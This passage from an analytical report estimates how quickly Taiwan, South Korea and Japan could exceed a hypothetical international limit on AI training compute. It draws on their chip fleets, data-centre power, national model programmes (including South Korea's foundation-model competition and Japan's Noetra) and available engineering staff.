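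People who can build and run the hardware are much easier to find. Asus and its cloud subsidiary helped plan and build systems that provide about 78% of the combined speed of Taiwan's machines on the TOP500, according to a news report quoted in edd's blog post *TOP 500 捷報* (2026). SETN reports that Visionbay.ai was the second company in Asia to pass Nvidia's test for clusters that train models commercially.

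The chip industry competes with AI teams for the same graduates. TSMC hires thousands of people a year, and its non-managerial staff in Taiwan earned more than NT$3 million ($95,000) on average in 2024, roughly four times the national average. MediaTek paid even more. A young engineer who wants to train language models would usually earn less at a Taiwanese university or start-up, have fewer chips to work with, and get better offers from California. This explains why Taiwan's AI teams are normally small. Competition for staff matters less in a breakout, which needs only hundreds of people. DeepSeek built its well-known models with about 200 researchers and engineers. The Taiwanese government could probably find that many capable people and pay them enough to join, but they would still have to learn to train a large model together, which seems likely to take at least several months.

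### The government's plan

President Lai Ching-te wants Taiwan to become an "AI island", according to Taiwan News. To pursue this, the government budgeted a little over NT$30 billion (just under $1 billion) in 2026 for the New Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects. Besides computing, the projects cover robotics, quantum computing, silicon photonics (moving data between chips with light), and help for ordinary businesses that want to use AI.

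Under NCHC's timetable, Taiwan's public computing capacity rises from 16 petaflops in 2024 to 116 in 2025, 196 in 2026 and 480 in 2029. The machines NCHC lists as built total 114 petaflops. By that measure, the government is about a year behind, because it reached the 2025 target in 2026. Another large machine could still close the gap, and NCHC has proposed one, called Nano 3, to replace a system that retires in 2027.

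Meeting the timetable in full wouldn't change much, because it allows for only 23 megawatts in 2029. That is enough for 20,000 to 28,000 H100-equivalents if all of it went to current AI chips, and Taiwan's factories make that many in half a day. The most important part of the plan for breakout is the computing centre that NCHC intends to open at Shalun, also in Tainan, in 2029. It would have 90 megawatts of power capacity and floors that can bear 2,500 kilograms per square metre, compared with 1,450 at the present centre. The stronger floors matter because modern AI racks are very heavy. With Rubin chips, 90 megawatts could power more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the government finishes Shalun on time and leaves most of it empty, it will have a powered site for a fleet of chips that it could seize from its factories in a day or two.

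### Can chips be turned into AI strength?

Some analysts think Taiwan can use its position in chips to become important in AI itself. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues for an "AI shield": if the world depended on Taiwan for AI infrastructure, research and governance as well as chips, an attack on it would do everyone more harm, and its allies would have more reason to defend it. The article also warns that dominance in chips can backfire, because the US government dislikes relying on TSMC and may use tariffs to force the company to move production.

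This view has some merit, for reasons that don't depend on Taiwan having a frontier lab. Taiwan's server makers know how to install new Nvidia systems before almost anyone else does, and Nvidia has its own reasons to showcase its machines there. Foxconn could fill more than 90% of a new cluster on its first day.

But the evidence so far suggests otherwise. After two decades of leadership in chipmaking, Taiwan has a few thousand publicly owned AI chips, and its AI models are built on American ones. The chip industry may even hold back domestic AI, since it takes engineers and electricity that an AI industry would need. Some of the companies best placed to build computing capacity in Taiwan are looking abroad. Taiwan Mobile agreed in June 2026 to work with GMI Cloud on AI data centres in regions including South-East Asia, the Americas and Europe, according to DIGITIMES's *鴻海也曾上門談合作 台灣大最終攜手GMI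 Cloud布局海外AIDC* (2026). A renewable-energy executive cited in Focus Taiwan's *Lack of low-carbon power could deter AI data center investment* (2026) thinks foreign investors may also stay away, because they want low-carbon electricity and Taiwan has little to spare.

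## South Korea's national model programme and planned computing

At least six South Korean companies have trained a large language model from scratch, whereas Taiwanese teams mostly adapt American models. Several of the South Korean companies used chips that the government lent them as part of a competition to produce a national foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. The science ministry launched the competition in June 2025.

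The competition's goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The comparison is with models from the previous six months (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*), so the target rises as the leading models improve. The competition has not met that goal, and the government now plans a much larger project. But the teams' first models already exceeded the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations proposed by Scher and colleagues, so South Korea could exceed a limit that low by repeating what it has already done.

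### The competition

The government set up a competition instead of choosing one national champion at the start. Fifteen groups of companies applied, and five won places in August 2025: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage (Kan, Wang and colleagues, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, 2026). Naver, LG and SK Telecom had all trained language models before ChatGPT was released. The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained, and to give the eliminated teams' resources to those still competing.

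For the first round, the ministry rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver, two teams with their own chips, and lent them to the other three teams, or about 1,000 each if they shared them equally. It also spent about $45 million on data for all the teams, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts, and gave each team about $2 million to buy more.

Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. NC AI came last in January 2026, and the other four were due to advance, but the ministry also disqualified Naver because its model used vision and audio encoders from Qwen, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a separate network that turns images or sound into numbers that the language model can process.

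Naver said it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. The rules had also been unclear. The government decided only after the teams had submitted their models that they could copy foreign designs but had to train every component themselves from untrained parameters. A government in a hurry could drop such a rule, but the rule forced the teams to practise the whole training process, and Taiwan's teams lack that experience.

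The ministry filled the empty place with Motif Technologies, which had split off from an AI software company called Moreh in February 2025. In August 2026 it cut Motif too, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives the scores without the rankings:

| Part of the score | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between best and worst |
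|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert review | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User tests | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

Motif had the strongest model on the main international index, but a lead on benchmarks could gain a team at most 4 points, while a poor result with users could lose it 5. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif had done somewhat worse than the others on usability. SK Telecom got credit for its large commercial deployments, and Upstage for putting its model into the web portal Daum and working with the chip designer FuriosaAI. These criteria are sensible if the aim is to get South Korean businesses using South Korean AI, but they are weak evidence of which team could train the most powerful model.

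Naver Cloud, one of the eliminated teams, won a separate government project in September to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). In an emergency, the government could call on engineers from Naver and Motif, which was also eliminated, as well as those from the finalists.

### How large and how good the models are

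The three surviving teams published the sizes of their first-round models around the end of 2025. All three models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. The compute estimates below therefore use the usual six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
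|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 236 billion | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | 519 billion | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Solar Open | Upstage | 102 billion | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

All three runs were at least 14 times larger than Foxconn's FoxBrain run in Taiwan, but about 250 to 350 times smaller than the run behind xAI's Grok 4.

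The chip loans suggest how much bigger the second-round models could be. Each team had about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026, or roughly 1,900 H100-equivalents. Running continuously for six months at 40% utilisation, these chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. SK Telecom and LG could add chips of their own, but the teams also needed much of the chip time for experiments, so the final training runs were probably smaller. Even 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would be only about a fortieth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

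Their test results are better than one might expect from this difference in compute. The ministry reported that Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That put it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. The other three models, K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2 and Solar Open2, all scored above 31.

A score of 47 would meet the 95% target only if the leading model scored less than 50. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored about 50 in January, and American developers released several stronger models by August. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes its tests, so scores from different months are only roughly comparable. Still, Motif 3 was probably at least half a year behind the frontier, and the three teams still in the competition were further behind.

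All four teams released their models openly in July, so anyone in Taiwan or Japan can download them. South Korea's lasting advantage is therefore the engineers who made the models.

### Is a competitive model cheap?

Kan and colleagues think these results show that training a decent model from scratch may cost less than most people believe. The government's total budget for the competition is about $350 million, a small fraction of what American labs spend.

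The final training runs cost much less than that. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so at a rental price of $2 an hour, a run the size of A.X K1's costs about $3 million. Failed experiments, data and salaries cost far more than the final run, and the companies paid for much of this themselves. The teams also learned from methods published by Chinese and American developers, which a breakout team could do too.

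Ministers have nevertheless decided that the competition was too small. At a press briefing in October, Ryu said that lending each company 1,000 GPUs would not be enough to keep up with the frontier (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The ministry had asked companies and experts whether handing out more GPUs under the same rules could close the gap, and they agreed that it should concentrate its resources instead. Companies that hope to receive the GPUs have an interest in giving that answer. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, also said in August that the competition's evaluation system lagged behind global standards (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

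The arithmetic supports what the ministers say about the frontier. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly the size of today's largest, would cost about $5.6 billion. Newer chips and lower precision would reduce that, but the experiments before the run would add to it.

Kan and colleagues are right about decent models, and the ministers are right about frontier ones. If an AI agreement sets a low limit, it is more worrying that decent models are cheap. Renting the computing for a run that just reaches 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million, which would hardly deter a state, or even a medium-sized company, from breaking such a limit.

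### The people

Government money has attracted few researchers from abroad. In the first round, the government offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit overseas talent, and only Upstage accepted. The ministry's 2027 budget plan included ₩25 billion (about $19 million) for frontier AI talent, less than 1% of what it set aside for GPUs (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). Meta reportedly offered individual researchers more than $19 million in 2025. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, has suggested bringing retired AI experts into university and company projects as mentors, since training new people takes years.

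But Motif's record suggests that a small new team can become good quickly. It produced the strongest South Korean model within 18 months of its founding, although its parent company had already worked on AI infrastructure for years. If the government combined engineers from Motif, Naver and the three remaining teams, it would have several hundred people who had trained large models, in groups that it could keep intact. South Korea could assemble a team for a run of 10²⁴ operations almost immediately. A run of 10²⁶ would probably take some months to prepare, because it would be about eight times larger than anything the government's loans could have supported by mid-2026.

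### The frontier project

Ryu said global competition had entered a new phase after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. The ministry is planning a separate frontier project in response to this competition and to fears that the United States will restrict access to its best models. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest ₩4.7 trillion ($3.5 billion), including ₩3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and ₩800 billion for training data. Private investors are supposed to match this investment.

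The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) puts the part for GPUs, data and talent at ₩4.6 trillion. The September plan gave ₩3.85 trillion for GPUs, ₩800 billion for data and ₩25 billion for talent, a total of ₩4.675 trillion, so the difference from ₩4.7 trillion is probably only rounding. The budget plan also contains a larger figure of ₩5.6 trillion, which includes other AI research.

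Reports differ much more on the private money. Ryu has mentioned only a corresponding private investment, which would bring the total to about ₩9–10 trillion. In a parliamentary hearing in October, opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha described a ₩16 trillion project, with ₩5 trillion from the state and ₩11 trillion from companies. 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* that Park was concerned the government would press companies to contribute.

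The ₩800 billion for data is meant to buy about a trillion tokens, a tenth or less of what each first-round model was trained on. That is roughly $600 per million tokens, so the ministry must have in mind material that experts write or check rather than text copied from the web.

Bae first considered giving the project to the two winners of the competition. But giving 10,000 GPUs to one or two companies would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry decided to hold a new open call and to buy shares instead of giving grants. By late October it had not decided whether to set up a special company for the purpose. The two finalists might get some preference, but companies that did not take part in the competition can also apply.

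The dates have also moved. Nam reported in October that the ministry would choose the two finalists by the end of 2026. According to 이, the third round runs until the end of January 2027 and the ministry will choose in mid-February. Ryu wanted to open the call for the frontier project as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipient as early as February. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) gives March 2027 as the start. Ryu also expects the state-owned Korea Development Bank to need considerable time to review the investment. If the GPU order were placed in mid-2027, the cluster might begin training around the end of the year, though Nvidia's Rubin shipments could easily be delayed.

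Some academics doubt that the country needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists, which would leave little use for the winners of the first competition. The government replies that industry also needs cheaper, specialised models. The two finalists are still supposed to get 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027.

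### What 10,000 Rubins amount to

"10,000 Vera Rubins" appears to mean 10,000 GPUs, though it could mean 20,000, because Nvidia sells two Rubin GPUs with each Vera processor. In coverage of a smaller government order in June 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) gives the speed of a Vera Rubin as 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is Nvidia's figure for a single Rubin GPU training in 4-bit arithmetic.

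At about four H100s per Rubin, the planned cluster comes to 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 90,000 if the team can train in 8-bit arithmetic. The lower figure is 2.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and about 0.6% of the roughly 7 million H100-equivalents that forecasts imply for OpenAI at the end of 2026. Taiwan's factories make 40,000 H100-equivalents in less than a day. If investors did put in ₩11 trillion, and all of it bought GPUs at the government's price, the cluster would grow to about 39,000 Rubins, or around 2% of OpenAI's probable fleet at the end of 2026.

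The budget allows a strangely high ₩385 million (about $285,000) per GPU, nearly six times the roughly $50,000 price of a Blackwell. The June order worked out at ₩200 million per GPU. Rubins cost more than Blackwells, and the budget must also cover servers and networks, and probably several years of operation. A government that wanted only chips could buy several times as many for the same money.

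Ryu says matching American companies is unrealistic and hopes instead to come close to China's best open-weight models. The cluster probably has enough computing power for that. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which the cluster could do in three days, although the Chinese models of 2027 will be much larger.

### The 260,000 GPUs

In October 2025 Nvidia announced a far bigger plan to supply South Korea with up to 260,000 Blackwell GPUs. The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai would each get about 50,000 and Naver Cloud would get 60,000, so private companies would own about four-fifths of them. Bae said in November 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed the plan after Jensen Huang's resignation, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). The 260,000 figure is a maximum, so Nvidia and its customers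 could still settle on far fewer.

Few of the GPUs seem to have arrived. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 4,000 Blackwells running at Naver Cloud and about 1,000 at SK Telecom on 1 July 2026, together 2% of the planned 260,000. The index relies on public disclosures and probably misses some clusters. For example, it lists no Blackwell cluster at NHN Cloud or Kakao, although the government ordered about 13,000 GPUs, including some 10,000 Blackwells, through Naver and those two companies in 2025. Even if all of those were running and counted towards the plan, the total would be about 6%.

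The government is also adding to its own supply. In June it ordered 10,000 recent GPUs, including some Rubins, for about ₩2 trillion. Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and a smaller company, Elice, will install and run them. The 2027 budget includes another ₩250 billion for a free public chatbot, part of which is for renting about 2,000 B200s. The ministry thinks these can serve ten million people a day. In a breakout, it could switch off the chatbot and use the B200s for training.

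The table compares these fleets, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation throughout.

| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ | Time for 4 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One competition team's loan, late 2026 (1,000 B200s) | 2,500 | 12 days | 3 years | Over a century |
| Blackwells that Air Street Press counted in July 2026 | 12,500 | 2 days | 8 months | 25 years |
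| Frontier project (10,000 Rubins) | 40,000 | 17 hours | 10 weeks | 8 years |
| The full 260,000 Blackwells | 650,000 | 1 hour | 5 days | 6 months |

The last row is too optimistic, because five owners will spread those GPUs over many sites, and ordinary links between data centres are much slower than those inside one. Samsung and Hyundai also want theirs largely for factories, robots and cars. But each owner's share would equal at least 125,000 H100s, more than three times the frontier cluster. The biggest change in South Korea's breakout capacity could therefore come from ordinary corporate purchases. An agreement that covered only national AI projects would exclude them.

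### Electricity and sites

Power is less of a constraint in South Korea than in Taiwan. Demand peaks at nearly 100 gigawatts, more than twice Taiwan's peak, and a 110-megawatt site would add about 0.1% to that. The 10,000 Rubins would need about 33 megawatts, which one large existing data centre could provide. All 260,000 Blackwells would need about 600 megawatts.

Getting power to data centres is difficult because most of them are in or near Seoul, while the big power stations are on the coasts. Since 2023 the state-controlled utility, KEPCO, has been able to refuse new connections of 5 megawatts or more if they would strain the grid. Since 2024 a user that wants 10 megawatts or more around Seoul has also needed to pass a grid assessment. Developers have responded by planning their largest sites far from the capital.

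On the east coast, nuclear and coal plants can generate about 17 gigawatts, but in recent years the lines to the Seoul region could carry only about 11. Local opposition has delayed a new line for years, so some coal plants have stood idle for long periods. This unused generating capacity is probably a large part of why GS Group chose Donghae, where it already runs a coal plant of about 1.2 gigawatts, for a 2.4-gigawatt AI data centre. GS broke ground there on 28 November 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). The first half should open in 2029. The whole project could cost up to ₩120 trillion ($90 billion) including chips, about 25 times the state's investment in the frontier project.

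SK and Amazon are building a smaller centre at Ulsan in the south-east, next to an SK gas-fired power station. The government's National AI Computing Centre will be in Haenam in the far south-west, where solar farms often produce more than the local grid can send north. Samsung SDS leads the group of companies behind it.

| Site | Planned power | H100-equivalents it could run with Rubin chips | Planned opening |
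|---|---|---|---|
| Haenam, National AI Computing Centre | 40 MW at first | about 48,000 | 2028 |
| Ulsan, SK and Amazon | about 100 MW | about 120,000 | In stages, 2027–2029 |
| Donghae, GS Group, first phase | 1,200 MW | about 1.4 million | 2029 |

None of these sites would help much in a breakout before 2028. Until then the government would have to use existing data centres or, like Taiwan, take over a factory's power connection. This shouldn't be hard for a fleet of 40,000 H100-equivalents.

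The Donghae data centre could greatly increase South Korea's computing power in 2029, if GS finds customers for it. President Lee Jae Myung hopes it will attract global companies, so most of its chips would probably belong to foreign owners. The government could still seize them, and the centre could hold about 35 times as many H100-equivalents as the cluster the government is buying for itself.

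## Japan's national model company and planned computing

Japan's government is paying for nearly three times as many Rubin GPUs as South Korea plans to buy for its frontier project, but they won't start running until June 2028. The GPUs will go to Noetra, a Tokyo company that SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda set up to build a national foundation model for robots and factories. The planned cluster is equivalent to about 110,000 H100s, slightly more than the hypothetical fleet of 100,000. If Noetra keeps to its schedule, Japan will then have the chips, the powered building and an experienced team in one place, a combination that neither Taiwan nor South Korea has yet.

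### Noetra

On 30 June 2026 the economy ministry, METI, chose Noetra and AIST, a state research institute, to run a five-year project called FRONTia. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* puts first-year funding at ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion). The total could reach ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) by March 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. Japan may not spend all of it, because outside experts will review the project annually and could recommend ending it.

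Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Noetra. They include Hitachi, the robot maker Fanuc, Japan's three largest banks, and several AI model developers, such as Preferred Networks, Sakana AI and Rakuten. The telecoms company NTT, which has its own models, isn't on the list of major participants. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, previously ran SoftBank's work on language models. He calls the company a last chance for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*).

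The cluster will have about 27,500 Rubin GPUs in 382 racks. Tom's Hardware estimates that the racks will cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, so the first year's funding would roughly pay for them. The estimate works out to $70,000 to $100,000 per GPU. South Korea has budgeted about three times as much per GPU, but its figure probably covers more than the racks.

The chips will go to Sakai, near Osaka, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Construction should begin in April 2027. NVIDIA (2026) puts the site's capacity at 140 megawatts, or 5.1 kilowatts per GPU, but a Rubin needs only about 3.3 kilowatts, including cooling. The spare power may be for a later expansion of the site, which NVIDIA also mentions. At 3.3 kilowatts each, 140 megawatts could run about 42,000 Rubins, or roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents.

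### What the cluster could train

How long the 27,500 GPUs would take to train a model depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic, because a Rubin GPU is more than four times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 40% utilisation. The last row is also based on the assumption that the largest training runs will keep growing four- to fivefold a year until the cluster opens.

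| Training run | Operations | Time in 16-bit | Time in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 6 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Hypothetical breakout model | 10²⁶ | 26 days | 6 days |
| Roughly today's largest | 4 × 10²⁷ | 3 years | 8 months |
| Largest in mid-2028, if growth continues | 3–4.5 × 10²⁸ | 23–32 years | 5–7 years |

Noetra therefore could not match the leading developers in 2028 with this cluster alone. If an agreement had frozen AI at today's level, the same cluster could reach that level in about eight months, provided the team could train reliably in 8-bit arithmetic. It could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations within a month at either precision.

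Noetra can start training before 2028. It plans to release its first model by March 2027, using computing that Japanese companies already operate. SoftBank has promised to provide infrastructure, and its GPUs are equivalent to about 13,700 H100s. If Noetra could use all of them for three months, it could do about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, 40 times the treaty ceiling. It will probably get far less computing than that because SoftBank has other customers.

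### Robots and general ability

The early stages of building AI for robots are much the same as those of building a rival to ChatGPT, though the goal sounds less worrying. NEDO, the government agency that manages the project, lists three areas of development in its *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*. The first is a model with general knowledge, logical reasoning and the ability to follow instructions. The second is images, sound and video, and the third is the physical world. NEDO expects to measure progress at first with existing tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

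Noetra's timetable follows the same order, with a reasoning model in the year to March 2027, a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and AI that understands physical space in fiscal 2030. Noetra has good reason to start with language, because a robot isn't much use if it can't understand a request or plan how to fulfil it.

The later stages will move the model away from the frontier, because learning how objects slip or feel to the touch takes computing power and staff that American developers would spend on programming and mathematics. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that if each of the 44 investors pushes for its own priorities, the model could end up ideal for none of them. It also doubts that competitors will readily hand over the factory data the project needs. These problems are serious for a commercial product, but they would matter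 much less to a government that wanted one powerful general model and could ignore the investors.

Nothing about the hardware is specific to robots. Noetra is buying Nvidia's standard racks and network, which Nvidia promotes for frontier AI training. Switching to a general model would mean stopping the current jobs and loading different data and code. The switch might take weeks if the team had recently trained a large language model and so had most of the data and code ready, but would probably take several months if the team had spent two years on robot video.

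The government would also have a better legal claim to these chips than to most others in Japan. NEDO commissioned FRONTia rather than subsidizing a private project, because it feared that no Japanese company could afford the GPUs alone. Under its usual contracts for commissioned projects, NEDO owns the major equipment it pays for. An AI agreement that exempted industrial or robotics projects would leave out what may be Japan's most useful asset for a breakout.

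### Other computing in Japan

Japan has more AI computing of its own than Taiwan, but not enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations quickly. The table excludes foreign cloud companies, and its training times again assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Owner | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Opening | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | About 10,000 GPUs, including 4,000 Blackwells | 13,700 | In stages, 2023–2025 | 7 months |
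| AIST (ABCI 3.0) | 6,128 H200s | 6,100 | January 2025 | 16 months |
| RIKEN, two machines | 2,140 Blackwells | 5,400 | Planned for 2026 | 18 months |
| Sakura Internet | About 10,000 GPUs planned | 18,900 | In stages to March 2028 | 5 months |
| Noetra | 27,500 Rubins | 110,000 | June 2028 | 26 days |

RIKEN is a national research institute, and NVIDIA (2025) describes its two machines as tools for scientific AI and quantum computing. Sakura Internet is a cloud company that has received large government subsidies for GPUs. It had about 2,000 H100s in 2024 and has been adding newer chips since. With those and several thousand GPUs at universities, the clusters now running probably total around 30,000 H100-equivalents. They are spread across many sites, so a single run could use only part of them.

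The telecoms company KDDI could add a good deal to this total. It runs a data centre in another part of the same Sakai complex, with 48 megawatts of capacity according to Mingtiandi's *Japan's KDDI Launches Service at 48MW Osaka AI Data Centre*. KDDI hasn't published the number of Blackwell GPUs there. If they used all the power, they would equal about 50,000 H100s, but new data centres rarely reach full capacity in their first year.

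Market figures suggest Japan has many more chips than these lists show. IDC says Noetra's first-year funding exceeds half of Japan's entire AI infrastructure market in 2025, so the market was worth less than about $4.8 billion. If half of that was spent on GPUs at $50,000 each, Japan could have added up to 120,000 H100-equivalents that year. American cloud companies probably own most of the chips missing from the lists. Amazon, for instance, plans to spend ¥2.26 trillion on its Japanese data centres between 2023 and 2027, though much of that will pay for buildings and ordinary servers.

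Japan's most famous supercomputer, Fugaku, adds little AI capacity because it has no GPUs. Researchers did train a 13-billion-parameter language model on it in 2024, using 380 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² operations. Its successor, FugakuNEXT, will combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia GPUs and should open around 2030. RIKEN is aiming for 600 exaflops (6 × 10²⁰ operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic, but that figure includes the gain from a shortcut that skips zeros, which roughly doubles the rated speed. Without the shortcut, FugakuNEXT would be slower for AI than Noetra's cluster, which opens two years earlier.

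### Japanese models and the people who build them

At least two Japanese teams exceeded 10²⁴ operations in 2024, a year before South Korea's competition began.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 172B | National Institute of Informatics | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| PLaMo-100B | Preferred Networks | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
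| Sarashina2-70B | SoftBank | 70 billion | 2.1 trillion | 9 × 10²³ |

The largest of these used slightly more compute than A.X K1, SK Telecom's first model in the South Korean competition, but was trained on a fifth as many tokens. A.X K1's mixture-of-experts design let SK Telecom get more from about the same computing power. SoftBank has since built a version of Sarashina with 460 billion parameters, which it uses to train smaller ones. NTT instead built a smaller model, tsuzumi 2, released in October 2025. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on one GPU, which suits hospitals and local governments that want to keep their data in-house.

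The developers mostly compare their models with others on Japanese-language tests, which they usually run themselves. The National Institute of Informatics reported that LLM-jp-3 beat GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. The best independent evidence is indirect. South Korea's Motif 3 led all models from outside the United States and China on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, so no Japanese model on it had scored higher. The index gives little weight to good Japanese prose or knowledge of local law, which Japanese customers care about. But the abilities relevant to an AI agreement are reasoning and programming, where Japan's models seem to be behind South Korea's.

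Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that former Google researchers co-founded in 2023, appears to be an exception. Its Fugu system divides a task among other developers' models and combines their answers. The company's *Sakana Fugu* reports that Fugu Ultra matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on engineering, science and reasoning tests. Sakana AI advertises Fugu as frontier ability without the risk of export controls, presumably because the system can replace one model with another. If every American developer withdrew access, though, Fugu could use only open-weight models. Sakana AI's skill at coordinating models might help a breakout team with its research, but the company hasn't trained the models that Fugu mostly relies on.

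Sakana AI's chief executive, David Ha, once thought a new venture had little chance of succeeding with a giant model, especially in Japan, where the resources to run data centres are scarce (The Standard, *Top Japan start-up Sakana AI touts nature-inspired tech*). But in October 2026 the company announced Sawara, a family of models that it plans to train from scratch (Sakana AI, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026), training of the small version should begin in December, with a release in spring 2027 and a larger version to follow.

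Ha now says that advances in AI have made training from scratch practical, according to 凤凰网's *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026). Ha has a product to promote, but South Korea's experience supports the claim for mid-sized models. Contrary Research's *Sakana AI* estimates that the company had only about 157 staff in June 2026.

A shortage of skilled staff may constrain Noetra more than a shortage of chips once its cluster opens. IDC describes Noetra's leaders as some of the few people in Japan who can build a foundation model from scratch. They include Tamba from SoftBank's Sarashina project and Daisuke Okanohara, who heads Preferred Networks. Noetra's development team should have about 100 engineers and researchers by March 2027, according to GENIAC (2026), the government's support programme for AI developers. Noetra intends to train many of them after hiring them, so not all will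 be experienced.

AIST leads a separate five-area research programme for FRONTia, and the choice of directors shows how few senior people are available. Okanohara and another Noetra manager, Yoshihisa Ijiri, each direct one area as well as working on the main model. The directors of two other areas are at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and might be unable or unwilling to help after a breach.

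Japan could probably assemble a team the size of DeepSeek's, about 200 people, from Noetra, Sakana AI, NTT and the National Institute of Informatics, though this would require nearly everyone with the right experience. The team could repeat a training run of 10²⁴ operations almost immediately. A run of 10²⁶ would be about 45 times larger than LLM-jp-3's, so preparing for it would probably take six months to a year today, and perhaps half that after Noetra has trained two or three models.

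### SoftBank's investments abroad

SoftBank Group, the parent of the telecoms company behind Noetra, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. It had invested about $35 billion by the end of 2025 and agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion, which was expected to bring its stake to about 13%. The $30 billion is nearly five times the maximum Japan's government will spend on Noetra. SoftBank is also a leading partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, and is developing sites in Texas and Ohio.

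SoftBank's investments give Japan's government little it could use in a breakout. A 13% shareholder can't demand OpenAI's model weights or tell the company's engineers what to train. The data centres are in the United States, outside Japan's control, and the US government could freeze SoftBank's assets if Japan broke an agreement. SoftBank could sell its shares before a breach and bring the money back to Japan, but the country can already afford a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It lacks experienced staff and buildings with power, and the investments have, if anything, drawn SoftBank's money and attention away from both.

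OpenAI's business in Japan could be more useful to the government. In March 2025, Reuters' *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports* described a plan to run OpenAI's agents at Sakai and train them on Japanese clients' data. If OpenAI stored a frontier model's weights there, the government could physically seize them, and having the model would save it far more time than any number of shares would. OpenAI would presumably encrypt the weights, though, and it could serve Japanese customers from abroad instead.

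### Electricity and sites

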